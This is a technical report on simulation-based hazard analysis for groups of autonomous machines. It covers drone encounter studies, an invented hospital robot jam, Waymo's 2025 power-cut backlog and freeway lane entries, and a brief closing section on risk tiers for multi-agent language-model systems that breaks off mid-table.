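The two aircraft began 0.5 nautical miles apart, or about 3,040 ft. At 94.25 knots, the speed in the main set of runs, two aircraft flying straight at each other would cover that distance in under ten seconds. The gentlest turn in the rules table, 3 degrees a second, has a radius at this speed equal to the starting distance between the aircraft.

At 234 degrees, the unmanned aircraft followed the Rules of the Air and the two passed 449.32 ft apart, which is too close. At 243 degrees, its emergency layer took over and they passed 1,787.84 ft apart. Downes and Chung count both runs as legal because each aircraft manoeuvred as the rules allow. They attribute such effects to the aircraft's constantly changing positions and to competition between the layers.

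The switch happened near 238.5 degrees. Beyond that point, the unmanned aircraft turned left to pass behind traffic coming from its right. Every give-way entry in the rules table is a right turn, so the left turn probably came from the emergency layer, which steers away from the traffic. If so, the aircraft was in more danger when the situation seemed too mild to trigger that layer. An engineer who tested only at 243 degrees would have concluded that the design kept a wide margin.

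The figure of 449.32 ft is far more precise than such a simple model can justify. It is 51 ft below the limit, a distance an aircraft at 94.25 knots covers in a third of a second, so a slightly different reaction time might have put the result above the limit. The jump to 1,788 ft is too large to dismiss this way and is the better evidence that the layers interact.

Downes and Chung had expected the switch, but not that the two aircraft could lock onto parallel tracks when flying at nearly the same speed. They called this "entrainment". If one aircraft is 2 knots faster than the other, it takes 15 minutes to pull half a nautical mile ahead. Meanwhile, the unmanned aircraft may be unable to turn towards its destination because the other aircraft is in the way.

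Altogether, they found five kinds of behaviour in the runs at this speed and starting distance, depending on the relative heading:

| Behaviour | What happens |
|---|---|
| Entrainment | The aircraft fly side by side at nearly the same speed |
| Direct avoidance | The unmanned aircraft obeys the rules and keeps clear |
| Avoidance with reduced separation | It obeys the rules but passes closer |
| Loss of safe separation | It has too little room for the right turn |
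| Suppressed rules | The emergency layer overrides the Rules of the Air |

### What guide words would have missed

Guide words work well for finding an aircraft's equivalents of pilot error. Downes and Chung list 11 leading causes of near misses from the UK Airprox Board, which investigates them, and attribute seven to pilots. "Did not see conflicting traffic" corresponds to the guide word NO, "late sighting" to LATE, and "flew too close" to LESS. A team using these guide words would have found all three causes without a simulation.

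The near miss at 234 degrees is harder to analyse. LESS distance describes it correctly, but a team would probably look for a fault such as a bad range sensor, much as a HAZOP team at the Millennium Bridge would have looked for a loose bearing. The actual cause was a lawful right turn made without enough room. CONFLICTING might have led the team to ask what happens when the rules layer and the emergency layer conflict. Even then, the team could not have worked out by discussion that the behaviour changes near 238.5 degrees.

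None of the seven guide words suggests entrainment. SAME, from the illustrative list for groups of machines, could have suggested it if someone had applied it to heading and speed. These are judgements about what a team would have noticed, because Downes and Chung did not first run a HAZOP without the simulation for comparison.

### From a table to a network of probabilities

A HAZOP table records that a flaw can cause a deviation, but not how strongly an observed deviation indicates that flaw. To represent this, Downes and Chung used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link carries a probability that new evidence can change. The network includes 15 possible flaws, each either present or absent, that lead to the seven deviations, one for each guide word. Other variables describe the encounter, such as the perceived direction of the traffic and the rate of turn.

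Other researchers had built a network of this kind for ships entirely from accident records. Unmanned aircraft had no such records, so Downes and Chung took the structure from the HAZOP table. They gave the entries for the encounter equal starting probabilities, so a separation below the minimum, for example, had the same one-in-three chance as each of the two wider zones. They then fed in the simulated encounter second by second to see which deviations became more probable as the aircraft approached each other.

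Downes's 2013 thesis, *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, used Monte Carlo simulations of an improved model to update the network. To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated encounters include a range-sensor flaw, and the aircraft turns late in 150 of these and in 40 of the other 800. The probability of the flaw is 20% before the analyst sees how the aircraft behaves, and rises to 150/190, or 79%, after a late turn.

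This result depends heavily on how common the flaw was in the simulation. If only 20 of the 1,000 encounters had included it, and everything else had stayed in proportion, there would have been 15 late turns with the flaw and 49 without it. A late turn would then raise the probability of the flaw from 2% to only 23%. A simulation can show how often a flaw leads to a late turn, but someone still has to supply the rate at which real sensors develop the flaw. Downes accepts this and treats probability as a degree of belief that combines expert estimates with simulated results. He argues that this suits unique or hypothetical events that nobody could repeat.

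The network's structure is a more serious limitation. More simulation can change the probabilities, but it cannot add a cause that the HAZOP team left out. If the team lists only flaws, the network has no entry for "both aircraft obeyed the rules and there was not enough room", and the analyst could then blame a sensor for the near miss at 234 degrees. Whoever watches the simulations therefore has to add new causes to the table by hand.

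### The Lyapunov exponent

Downes also used the simulations to calculate a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small difference between two runs grows, as a sign of possible emergent behaviour. He linked the emergence measures to the deviation under study, so an analyst can look for the size of error at which the aircraft's behaviour becomes unpredictable, which neither the HAZOP table nor the network provides.

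The published encounter suggests that such an exponent would be useful near the switch at about 238.5 degrees. In two runs on either side of the switch, the unmanned aircraft's starting position differs by only ten feet, but it turns right in one run and left in the other. If its positions in the two runs are 2,000 ft apart after ten seconds, the exponent is ln(2,000/10)/10, or about 0.5 per second, which is high enough to attract attention.

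The exponent would be less useful for the other two findings. At 234 degrees, a small change in starting position may barely alter the path, so the exponent could be low even though the aircraft pass too close. When the aircraft lock onto parallel tracks, slightly different starts may lead to similar results, and the exponent could be negative. An analyst who examined only runs with a high exponent could therefore miss the behaviour that surprised Downes and Chung most. Checking the 500 ft limit would catch the near miss, but not the parallel tracks if they were far enough apart.

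### The questionnaire

Downes and Chung wanted to know whether specialists could have predicted the simulated behaviour from experience alone. They described a way of measuring the validity of the results (Downes and Chung, 2012), and Downes then gave people with relevant expertise a questionnaire containing outputs from the model. He concluded from their responses that the quality of a HAZOP depends on its participants' experience and expertise.

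This supports giving a team more than its own intuition, but it does not show that the network or the exponent improves the team's work. Downes argues only that simulated probabilities "might" make up for missing expertise. To test this, someone could give the same encounter to two equally experienced teams, show the simulation to only one, and count the hazards each finds. In 2011, Downes and Chung proposed comparing their combined method with a conventional aerospace assessment, which would also show whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

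### How far the results apply

The model has only two dimensions, so neither aircraft can climb or descend. Climbing or descending to avoid a collision is the basis of the ACAS X system described earlier, and it might remove the near miss at 234 degrees. The model also omits banking. A level turn of 24 degrees a second at 94.25 knots requires a bank of about 64 degrees, and rolling into it takes up part of an encounter that lasts only seconds, so the sharpest turns in the simulation are probably optimistic.

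In the HAZOP row, the other aircraft's pilot is unaware of the conflict, but the simulated aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, including those that require it to give way. A pilot who had not seen the unmanned aircraft would fly on. The separations at 234 and 243 degrees might then be quite different, so the simulation does not fully test the scenario in the table.

Because the study involves only two aircraft, it also cannot reveal hazards that need three, such as the conflicting ACAS X messages that sent three aircraft towards the same point.

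No other team appears to have repeated the encounter or developed the network further. Later researchers have combined hazard analysis with simulation in other ways. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022), which presents an early version of the two-layer method for robot workplaces, starts from a similar criticism that HAZOP and STPA both rely on human reasoning. But its method searches for unsafe sequences of actions instead of estimating which flaw caused a deviation. Repeating the encounter would be a modest project, since Downes and Chung published the rules table, the layers and the main starting conditions. A new team could first add height and a pilot who does not react, then check whether the switch near 238.5 degrees is still there.

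## Turning observed trajectories into identified hazards

A simulation that ends in a jam gives the analyst a trajectory, the record of one run. For thirty robots logged ten times a second, an hour of it contains more than a million positions. A hazard is a class of states, and its causes have to be things a designer can change. The analyst therefore has to generalise from an event, such as "Robot 7 met robot 12 by the fire door at 14:32", to a hazard, such as "Robots from opposite directions can trap one another beside the fire door".

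No calculation can turn observed trajectories into hazards, because somebody has to decide which trajectories belong together. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly (2008), in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*, describe hazards as a view that engineers impose on a system to keep the huge number of possible accidents and causes manageable. They say there is no hard rule for when two hazards are distinct.

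### From one jam to a hazard-log entry

The procedure below uses an invented example. A hospital corridor is 2.4 metres wide but narrows to 1.8 metres beside the fire door. The robots are 60 centimetres wide and stop when another robot comes within a metre. Two robots can pass in the wide part, with 1.2 metres between them, but not in the narrow part, where the gap would be 60 centimetres. A robot that meets another head-on waits for up to six seconds and then backs out, unless something is within a metre behind it. In simulations without injected faults, robots block the fire door on 20 of 1,000 days.

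The analyst first uses the earlier safety criterion to define a breach as the fire door being blocked for more than ten seconds in a row. The analyst has to time how long the door is blocked rather than how long each robot blocks it, because a line of slow robots can block the door for that long even though none of them stays there for ten seconds.

The next task is to find the point of no return. The analyst takes one of the 20 runs, goes back to several moments before the breach, and restarts the simulation 100 times from each with new random numbers:

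| Seconds before the breach | Restarts that end in a breach |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4 of 100 |
| 40 | 9 of 100 |
| 30 | 38 of 100 |
| 20 | 97 of 100 |

The jam becomes almost certain between 30 and 20 seconds before the breach. In that interval of the recording, the last of four robots, two from each side, passes the final junction where it could have turned off. The analyst cuts the run here because everything later, including the queue of twelve robots, results from the jam and would distract from its causes.

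The analyst then cuts the other 19 runs the same way, reduces each to a short list of events and groups the lists. In 14 runs, two robots from each side meet in the narrow part. In five, a queue for the lift reaches the fire door, and in one, a nurse stops a robot there to unload it.

To find the causes of the largest group, the analyst goes back to a minute before each breach, changes one factor and reruns the simulation with the original random numbers:

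| Change | Runs that still end in a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Robots carry no load | 14 of 14 |
| No nurses in the corridor | 13 of 14 |
| Second robot from the lift leaves 20 seconds later | 2 of 14 |
| Robots stop at 50 centimetres instead of a metre | 0 of 14 |
| Narrow part widened to 2.4 metres | 0 of 14 |

In both exceptions in the fourth row, a robot from a side ward took the place of the delayed one. A real cause can seem harmless when a substitute is available, so the analyst sometimes has to change two factors together. The fifth row identifies a cause but not necessarily a good remedy, since robots that stop later may hit people.

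The analyst can now state the general condition: at least two robots from each side pass their last junction before the narrow part is clear. This leaves out the robots' numbers, the time of day and the lift, none of which is essential. The entry goes into the hazard log, the maintained record of each hazard and what the team has done about it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Two robots face each other beside the fire door, each with another robot close behind, and none can move |
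| Causes | Corridor too narrow for the stopping distance; robots leave the lift in pairs; nothing limits entry to the narrow part |
| Consequences | Fire door blocked until someone moves a robot; people may be unable to escape |
| Existing control | Robots back out, but only if nobody is behind them |
| Proposed control | Robots wait at the last junction until no robot is coming the other way |
| Evidence | 14 of 1,000 simulated days; reruns with one factor changed |
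| Status | Open |

Finally, the analyst tests the entry on 1,000 fresh days. Suppose the condition occurs on 18 of them and the door is blocked on 15 of those. On the other three, a nurse pushes a robot aside in time. The door is also blocked on six days when the condition does not occur, each time by the queue for the lift, so that queue needs its own entry. The proposed control also needs to be tested on fresh runs, because robots waiting at a junction may block something there.

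### Rules from a simulated military unit

In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (2006), Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly automated part of this work. They simulated a military unit fighting guerrillas. In the simulation, drones fly fixed search routes and add the enemy positions they find to a shared picture. Unmanned guns fire at these positions until the drones report that the enemy is weak enough, and then helicopters bring in infantry.

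Alexander and colleagues' method uses guide words from HAZOP and SHARD to list deviations, but their trial included only failures of individual machines, such as "drone 4 has lost communications". Each of the 18 failures could be present or absent, which gives about 260,000 combinations. The team ran every combination and identified three hazards by hand. They then gave 8,000 of the runs to a learning program to see whether it would lead to the same three.

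For each possible accident, they made a table with one row per run and one column per failure, and labelled each run either "safe" or with the name of the accident. They discarded runs in which only other accidents happened. The C4.5 algorithm turned each table into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. They chose trees because people can read them, unlike most neural networks.

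The tree for a collision between drones 1 and 4 tests only whether drone 4 has lost its air sensors. The tree for a gun hitting helicopter 1 predicts the accident when drone 4 has lost communications, drone 2 has not, and gun 3 is either firing accurately or scattering its shots widely.

An analyst can use this rule to produce the accident in the simulator, but it doesn't explain why the accident happens. To find out, Alexander and colleagues watched some of the runs. Without drone 4's reports, the unit discovers the enemy positions in a different order, so the guns and helicopters also go to them in a different order and can end up at the same one together. If drone 2 fails as well, the order changes again and the helicopter is safe. The researchers judged the accident plausible because gunfire and helicopters concentrate on the same few places just after the drones find them. Drone 4's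 route covered many enemy positions, so they proposed dividing these positions more evenly among the drones, perhaps with an extra drone.

That remedy makes the unit less dependent on drone 4, but it doesn't stop the guns from firing at a place where a helicopter is landing. The handmade list gave the hazard as "friendly forces in field of fire of inaccurate artillery", but accurate fire also hits the helicopter. The hazard is that the guns can fire at a position while a helicopter is there. The rule suggests a better, more direct control, which would be to hold fire on that position until the helicopter has left.

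The trees vary a great deal in how much they add. Their reported accuracy looks less impressive beside that of a program that always guesses the commoner label, which follows from the number of runs in each table:

| Accident | Runs with the accident | Rules in the tree | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun hits helicopter 1 | 14 | 5 | 99.5% | 93.2% |
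| Drones 1 and 4 collide | 2,048 | 2 | 100% | 91.4% |
| Drones 3 and 4 collide | 3,904 | 2 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Enemy hits helicopter 1 | 6,657 | 54 | 96.7% | 97.2% |

For enemy fire on helicopter 1, only 192 of the 8,000 runs were safe, so always predicting the accident would have been slightly more accurate than the tree with 54 rules. Alexander and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same runs they used to build the trees. They had already run all 260,000 combinations and could have tested the rules on the other 252,000, but they report no such test.

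The rules covered all three hazards, but the hazards were already known, and the paper leaves open whether an engineer who saw only the rules would have discovered them. Its abstract accordingly calls the results "potential causal relationships".

### Grouping trajectories

Later researchers have automated the grouping of runs. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two self-driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway, where another car had learned to provoke collisions. They turned each failure into a sequence of events, such as cutting in or braking, linked each sequence to the ones most like it, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. This reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 patterns, which they then analysed by hand. However, the method cannot separate failures by a cause that is missing from the list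 of event types, such as a wet road.

Before clustering, a program discarded collisions that the other car had caused unfairly, for example by cutting in too close. When both cars travel at the same speed, the smallest fair gap is five metres plus the distance covered in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. At 25 metres a second, this gap is 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be 30 metres, and the program would discard some of the collisions it had kept as valid. The filter makes sense for judging one controller, but in a fleet it would hide hazards, because the car that cuts in too close may also belong to the fleet.

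The choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of algorithm. *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling for Informed Car-To-Driver Handover in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a method for warning a driver who has to take over from a car. The method simulates many possible futures and clusters them by reward, a score for how well each one went. Two failures with different causes can have the same score, so these clusters are better suited to a quick warning than to a hazard log. Chen and colleagues describe work by Sharma and others that clusters heatmaps of where agents were and when. Heatmaps would separate jams at the fire door from jams at the lift, but perhaps not two jams at the same door with different causes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method that looks for recurring kinds of failure in the logs of machines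 already in use, without labelled examples.

### Choosing what to record

Alexander and colleagues argue for machine learning partly because nobody knows beforehand which features of a run matter. But a learning program can use only the features it is given, which in the military example were the 18 failures. The order in which the drones found the enemy was the key to the accident, but the program did not receive it.

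In the hospital, an analyst using a table with columns for fleet size, load and battery level might derive the rule "jams occur with more than 25 robots". The rule could be true but of little use, because it omits that a robot can't back out when another is close behind it. The analyst can look for two runs with identical rows but different outcomes, work out what differed between them, and add that as a column.

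The questions experts ask are a reasonable guide to which variables to record first. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) collects questions that swarm experts would ask when debugging unexpected behaviour, including where the swarm is, whether its route is free of collisions, what its sensors cannot detect and how its size was chosen. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a research roadmap for simulation, proposes automatically deriving a graph of causes and effects from either the simulation model or its inputs and outputs. A graph derived from the model could include variables that no expert had thought to record.

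### Correlation and cause

Long queues and blocked doors occur together in the hospital runs, and a learning program could easily use the queues to predict the blocked doors even though the blocked doors cause the queues. Discarding the data after each run's point of no return removes many such false causes. Repeating a run with one factor changed tests the remaining candidates.

The military study was better protected than most because Alexander and colleagues set the failures themselves. Across all 260,000 combinations, each failure is present in exactly half of the runs and independent of the others, so a difference in outcomes must be an effect of the failure within the model. Some of this protection is lost when the analyst uses only some of the runs and then discards more based on their outcomes. The tree for the gun and helicopter 1 was based on 206 runs. Many of the 7,794 runs left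 out may match the rule even though the gun missed.

Several tools go further than comparing finished runs:

- *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) restarts a simulation many times from an earlier moment and ranks features by how closely they correlate with the action in question. A queue that grows in the same restarts as the jam would still rank high.
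- *Why did I fail?* (2022) builds a causal network from simulated robot tasks, such as stacking cubes, and explains a failure by contrasting it with a success. The network also worked for several real robots without retraining. For a fleet, it would need variables for what the neighbouring robots were doing.
- A tool by Lam and Barber, which Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly recommend, starts from an event in the log and works backward, using stored knowledge of which kinds of event can cause which others.

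Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly warn that such a trace can be so convincing that engineers stop looking for other explanations. A rerun is a good safeguard. If 13 of the 14 jams still happen without the nurses, then nurses getting in the way cannot be the main cause. Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling (2008), in *Framework for Empirical Exploration of Emergence using Multi-Agent Simulation*, base their method on such reruns. The investigator forms a hypothesis about what causes the group's behaviour, changes the model accordingly and runs it again. Their case study of animals forming herds had not yet reached that stage.

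A live system cannot be rerun, so *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses Granger tests, which check whether one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's. In simulations where 10% of the agents were hostile, the method ranked the right agent first 97% of the time. This is a good result for finding a responsible agent, but no single agent is responsible for the corridor jam.

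### Runs that break no stated rule

The procedure starts with a breach, so it never examines a run without one. If thirty robots keep the fire door clear but leave one ward without deliveries for three hours, the program records a safe day unless somebody has written a rule about deliveries. Alqithami's method has the same limit, since it treats behaviour as harmful only if it violates a rule the designers have declared. Downes and Chung found the simulated aircraft that locked onto parallel tracks because they were looking at the tracks.

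An analyst can cluster all the runs, including the safe ones, and watch one from each cluster. If 1,000 runs form 15 clusters, this means watching 15 runs. A behaviour that occurs only twice may disappear into a larger cluster, so the runs that fit their clusters worst are also worth watching. An emergence score can also filter the runs, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

Paunovski and colleagues plan to search automatically for invariants, properties that hold at a given point in every run. In the hospital, "every ward gets a delivery each hour" might hold on 998 days out of 1,000. It is then not strictly an invariant, but the two exceptions are the days to examine. Even a familiar pattern is hard to detect automatically. Their herd detector worked well at moderate population sizes but had problems when the number of animals rose or fell sharply, and they could judge it only against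 their own intuition of what a herd looks like.

### Entries that fit one run too closely

The rule about helicopter 1 names drone 4, drone 2 and gun 3. It comes from a single scenario in which the enemy never moves, so with other enemy positions a different drone might matter, or none. Oddly, under this rule a second failure, in drone 2, makes the helicopter safe. Engineers would not adopt a failure as a safeguard, and this result suggests that the rule describes the timing of one scenario and that the general condition has not yet been identified.

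The analyst can test an entry by changing details that should not matter, such as renumbering the hospital robots, mirroring the corridor or moving the lift. If the jam no longer follows from the stated condition, the condition includes an incidental detail of the original setup. An entry can also be too general. "Robots may block the fire door" fits every breach and does not help the analyst choose a control. The fresh runs expose both errors, since many breaches remain unexplained if the entry is too narrow, and an entry that is too broad predicts breaches that do not occur.

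### Rare events

Simulation is least informative about the hazards that matter most to a safety engineer. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly point out that hazards that always happen soon become obvious, and that the main concern is those that are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

The earlier bound of about 3 in 1,000 per day, after 1,000 days without a jam, comes from a short calculation. If *p* is the probability of a breach on one day, the probability of *n* independent days without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

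*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Simulating ten times as many days without a breach lowers the bound to about 3 in 10,000 per day. At that rate, a single hospital could still have one jam every nine years, and a hundred similar hospitals could have 11 a year. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly mention a common target of no more than one death in a million years from all hazards combined, although targets vary widely. Supporting that figure this way would take about 1.1 billion simulated days without a death.

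The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If the 10,000 days consist of 100 starting layouts with 100 runs each, and the layout determines whether a jam occurs, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

The bound applies only to the conditions the analyst sampled, in the proportions sampled. Suppose the hospital evacuates a ward on one day in 1,000. About ten of the 10,000 simulated days will then include an evacuation, and ten days without a jam show only that the probability of a jam on such a day is below about 26%. A blocked fire door is most dangerous on those days, so the analyst should simulate evacuations separately and give them their own bound. If the model contains no evacuations, no number of runs will provide a bound for them. The bound also doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real corridor.

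Analysts may also discard rare hazards deliberately. Alexander and colleagues gave every failure a probability of 10⁻³ and ignored rules with a combined probability below 10⁻¹¹. This excludes any rule that needs four failures, since its probability is 10⁻¹². But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which Alexander and colleagues admit is somewhat naive. An enemy who jams the radio could cut off four drones at once, and the probability of all four failures would then be that of one jamming attack.

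### What would count as systematic

Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, observe that "hazard" has no universally agreed definition and that no deterministic method exists for finding all of a system's hazards. A systematic analysis therefore can't guarantee completeness. More realistically, it should assign every breach to a log entry or a list of unexplained runs, support every cause with a rerun, and include only entries that have passed a test on fresh runs and state the conditions the team sampled. A second team with the same runs should arrive at largely the same entries.

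Published methods automate parts of this process. Humeniuk and colleagues automated the check for breaches and the grouping, and Alexander and colleagues automated the step from runs to candidate rules. In both cases, people still had to interpret the results. Finding remedies is usually a separate job. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) criticises earlier failure-finding methods for giving no guidance on mitigation, and proposes a search that predicts likely failures and suggests low-cost repairs. One of its examples is a drone swarm that loses its radio links.

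Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that the extended method, with both learned rules and causal traces, found "some interesting hazards" in two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry. They consider the method worthwhile if it finds a single hazard that other methods missed, even if some of its other findings are unrealistic. For a safety case, however, engineers have to argue that no serious hazard is missing. The three conclude that observation alone cannot provide confidence in that claim, and that engineers need a theory of when it is reasonable to believe a hazard analysis is complete.

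## Checking the analysis against systems in service

Once a group of machines is in use, its operator can check the hazard log against what happens. Suppose the hospital robots now wait at the last junction before the narrow part of the corridor, and the simulation with this control predicts a blocked fire door on one day in 100. If that prediction is right, the chance of four or more blocked days in the first 100 is less than 2%, so a fourth blocked day is a good reason to reopen the analysis. A single blocked day is reason enough if the cause isn't in the log.

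### What to record and when to analyse again

An operator can usually explain what one machine did from that machine's log, but to explain what a group did, the operator needs all the logs on a common clock, including where each machine was, what it was waiting for and which software it was running. The operator should also record near misses and hours of operation. If the fleet has doubled and each machine works the same hours, five jams in a month is a lower rate per machine-hour than it was before.

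Some indicators exist only at the group level. The limits below are examples, and an operator would take real ones from the group's design intent and from simulation.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a shared resource, such as a charger or a human operator | A queue that grows faster than it clears | 30 seconds |
| Machines standing still in one street or corridor | A jam | Three at once |
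| Share of the fleet that does the same thing within a minute | Identical rules that synchronise the machines | A fifth |
| Similar events at one place or with one software version | An error that all the machines share | The second event |

A new analysis should follow a breached limit, a control that did not work when it was needed, or a planned change such as new software, a new area or more machines. The addition of machines is easy to overlook because each machine stays the same.

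### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

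According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for five hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The count is a poor measure of the backlog because, as Waymo points out, it includes stops in ordinary traffic. The longest wait for an answer would be a better measure, but the filing does not give it.

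The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops rather than cars. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders, so the overload that stalled the cars also delayed the people trying to get them moved.

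Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Suppose also that each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for help at 15% of those signals.

| Cars in the dark area | Requests a minute at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
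| 100 | 7.5 | No backlog |
| 533 | 40 | The staff can just keep up |
| 800 | 60 | The queue grows until about 267 cars are stationary, each for nearly seven minutes |

The queue in the last row stops growing because waiting cars make no new requests. The critical number of 533 cars is a threshold, like the critical number of walkers on the Millennium Bridge. A small outage affects fewer than 533 cars, so a good record in small outages is no evidence of how the system will behave in a large one.

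By Waymo's account, the hazard was emergent, because the cars and staff followed their procedures and the danger came from the number of cars that sent requests at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. If a car stopped because it lost its connection, the cause would be an ordinary communication fault, which an FMEA should list. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, but nobody outside the company has the logs to check how many cars stopped for each reason.

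Some of the stationary cars also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case.

A HAZOP team could have anticipated the backlog with SAME, the guide word suggested earlier for groups of identical machines:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
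| Node | Requests from the whole fleet to remote staff |
| Design intent | No car waits in a traffic lane for more than 30 seconds for an answer |
| Guide word | SAME |
| Parameter | Time at which cars ask for help |
| Deviation | Hundreds of cars ask within a few minutes |
| Possible causes | Power cut across many districts; the same rule for dark signals in every car; more cars than the staff can support |
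| Consequences | Cars block junctions and one another; emergency vehicles cannot pass; the hotline for first responders is slow |
| Safeguards | Most cars cross dark signals without help; managers can suspend the service |
| Actions required | Calculate how many cars the staff can support in a blackout; withdraw cars before the queue reaches its limit; give the hotline its own staff |

Applying MORE to the number of requests would have led to the same row. Such a row is easy to write in hindsight, but the team would have needed only facts that Waymo already had: the rule for dark signals, the size of the fleet and the number of staff. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive.

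Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. These changes deal well with another power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could cause a surge of requests for different reasons. Marking a region also removes a human check from some crossings. A car might then, for example, treat a signal as dark after its power has returned, so marking needs its own row in the analysis.

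California's 2026 rules set two more limits to watch. According to Sierra Daily News, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local officials can order driverless vehicles out of an emergency zone. A team should apply SAME to that order too, because every car in the zone will try to leave at the same time.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began resuming the trips on 25 June.

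The entries then started again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these entries. It was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

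Press reports differ on whether three Waymo cars entered a freeway closure before or after a software update. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the recall notice, which dates an entry by three cars to a few days after the update on 6 November. These may be two separate events. The later entry shows that the update did not solve the problem, but an entry on 5 November would not be evidence either way because it came before the update.

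The several cars in one closure ran the same software and met the same cones, and the published evidence suggests that they repeated the same error rather than behaving as a group. In the first recall report, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Either error could take a car into a closed lane with no other Waymo nearby. If every car recognised the zone and gave it the right priority, the hazard would disappear.

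This could change if the logs showed that some cars had followed others in, for example because the software treated a car ahead as a sign that the lane was open. An analyst could check for this by replaying each later car's approach without the earlier cars.

Repeated errors are also a reason for an operator to keep a hazard log entry open until there is enough evidence from service to close it. The hazard here is a car driving at speed in a closed lane, and a software update removes at most some of its causes. Cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days to 6 November, or about once every four and a half days. By the same reasoning as for simulated days without a jam, the operator would need about 14 days without a car entering a closed lane to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 to be confident of a tenfold fall. Both figures assume the same amount of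 freeway driving and independent events. Seven cars entering one closure are closer to one event than to seven, so the real periods would be longer.

A similar problem arose with school buses. Claims Journal reports that the regulator is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped buses, because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update.

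### Language-model agents across organisations

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Companies increasingly use several agents together, for instance to process insurance claims. The agents may be copies of one model, in which case they may all do the same thing at once, like the quarry haulers.

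*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, covers groups of agents under one owner. It describes six failure modes: errors that cascade from agent to agent, misunderstood messages, similar models that fail together, conformity, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting goals. The approach resembles an FMEA, but the failures are in interactions rather than parts. The institute recommends testing in stages, starting with simulation and increasing the possible harm only gradually.

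The follow-up in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that belong to different organisations. Its three tiers are based on the minimum set of rules that all the agents share. This report adds the vehicle examples for comparison.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Comparable vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls all of them | Haulers in one company's quarry |
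| Federated | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | A platoon of trucks from rival firms |
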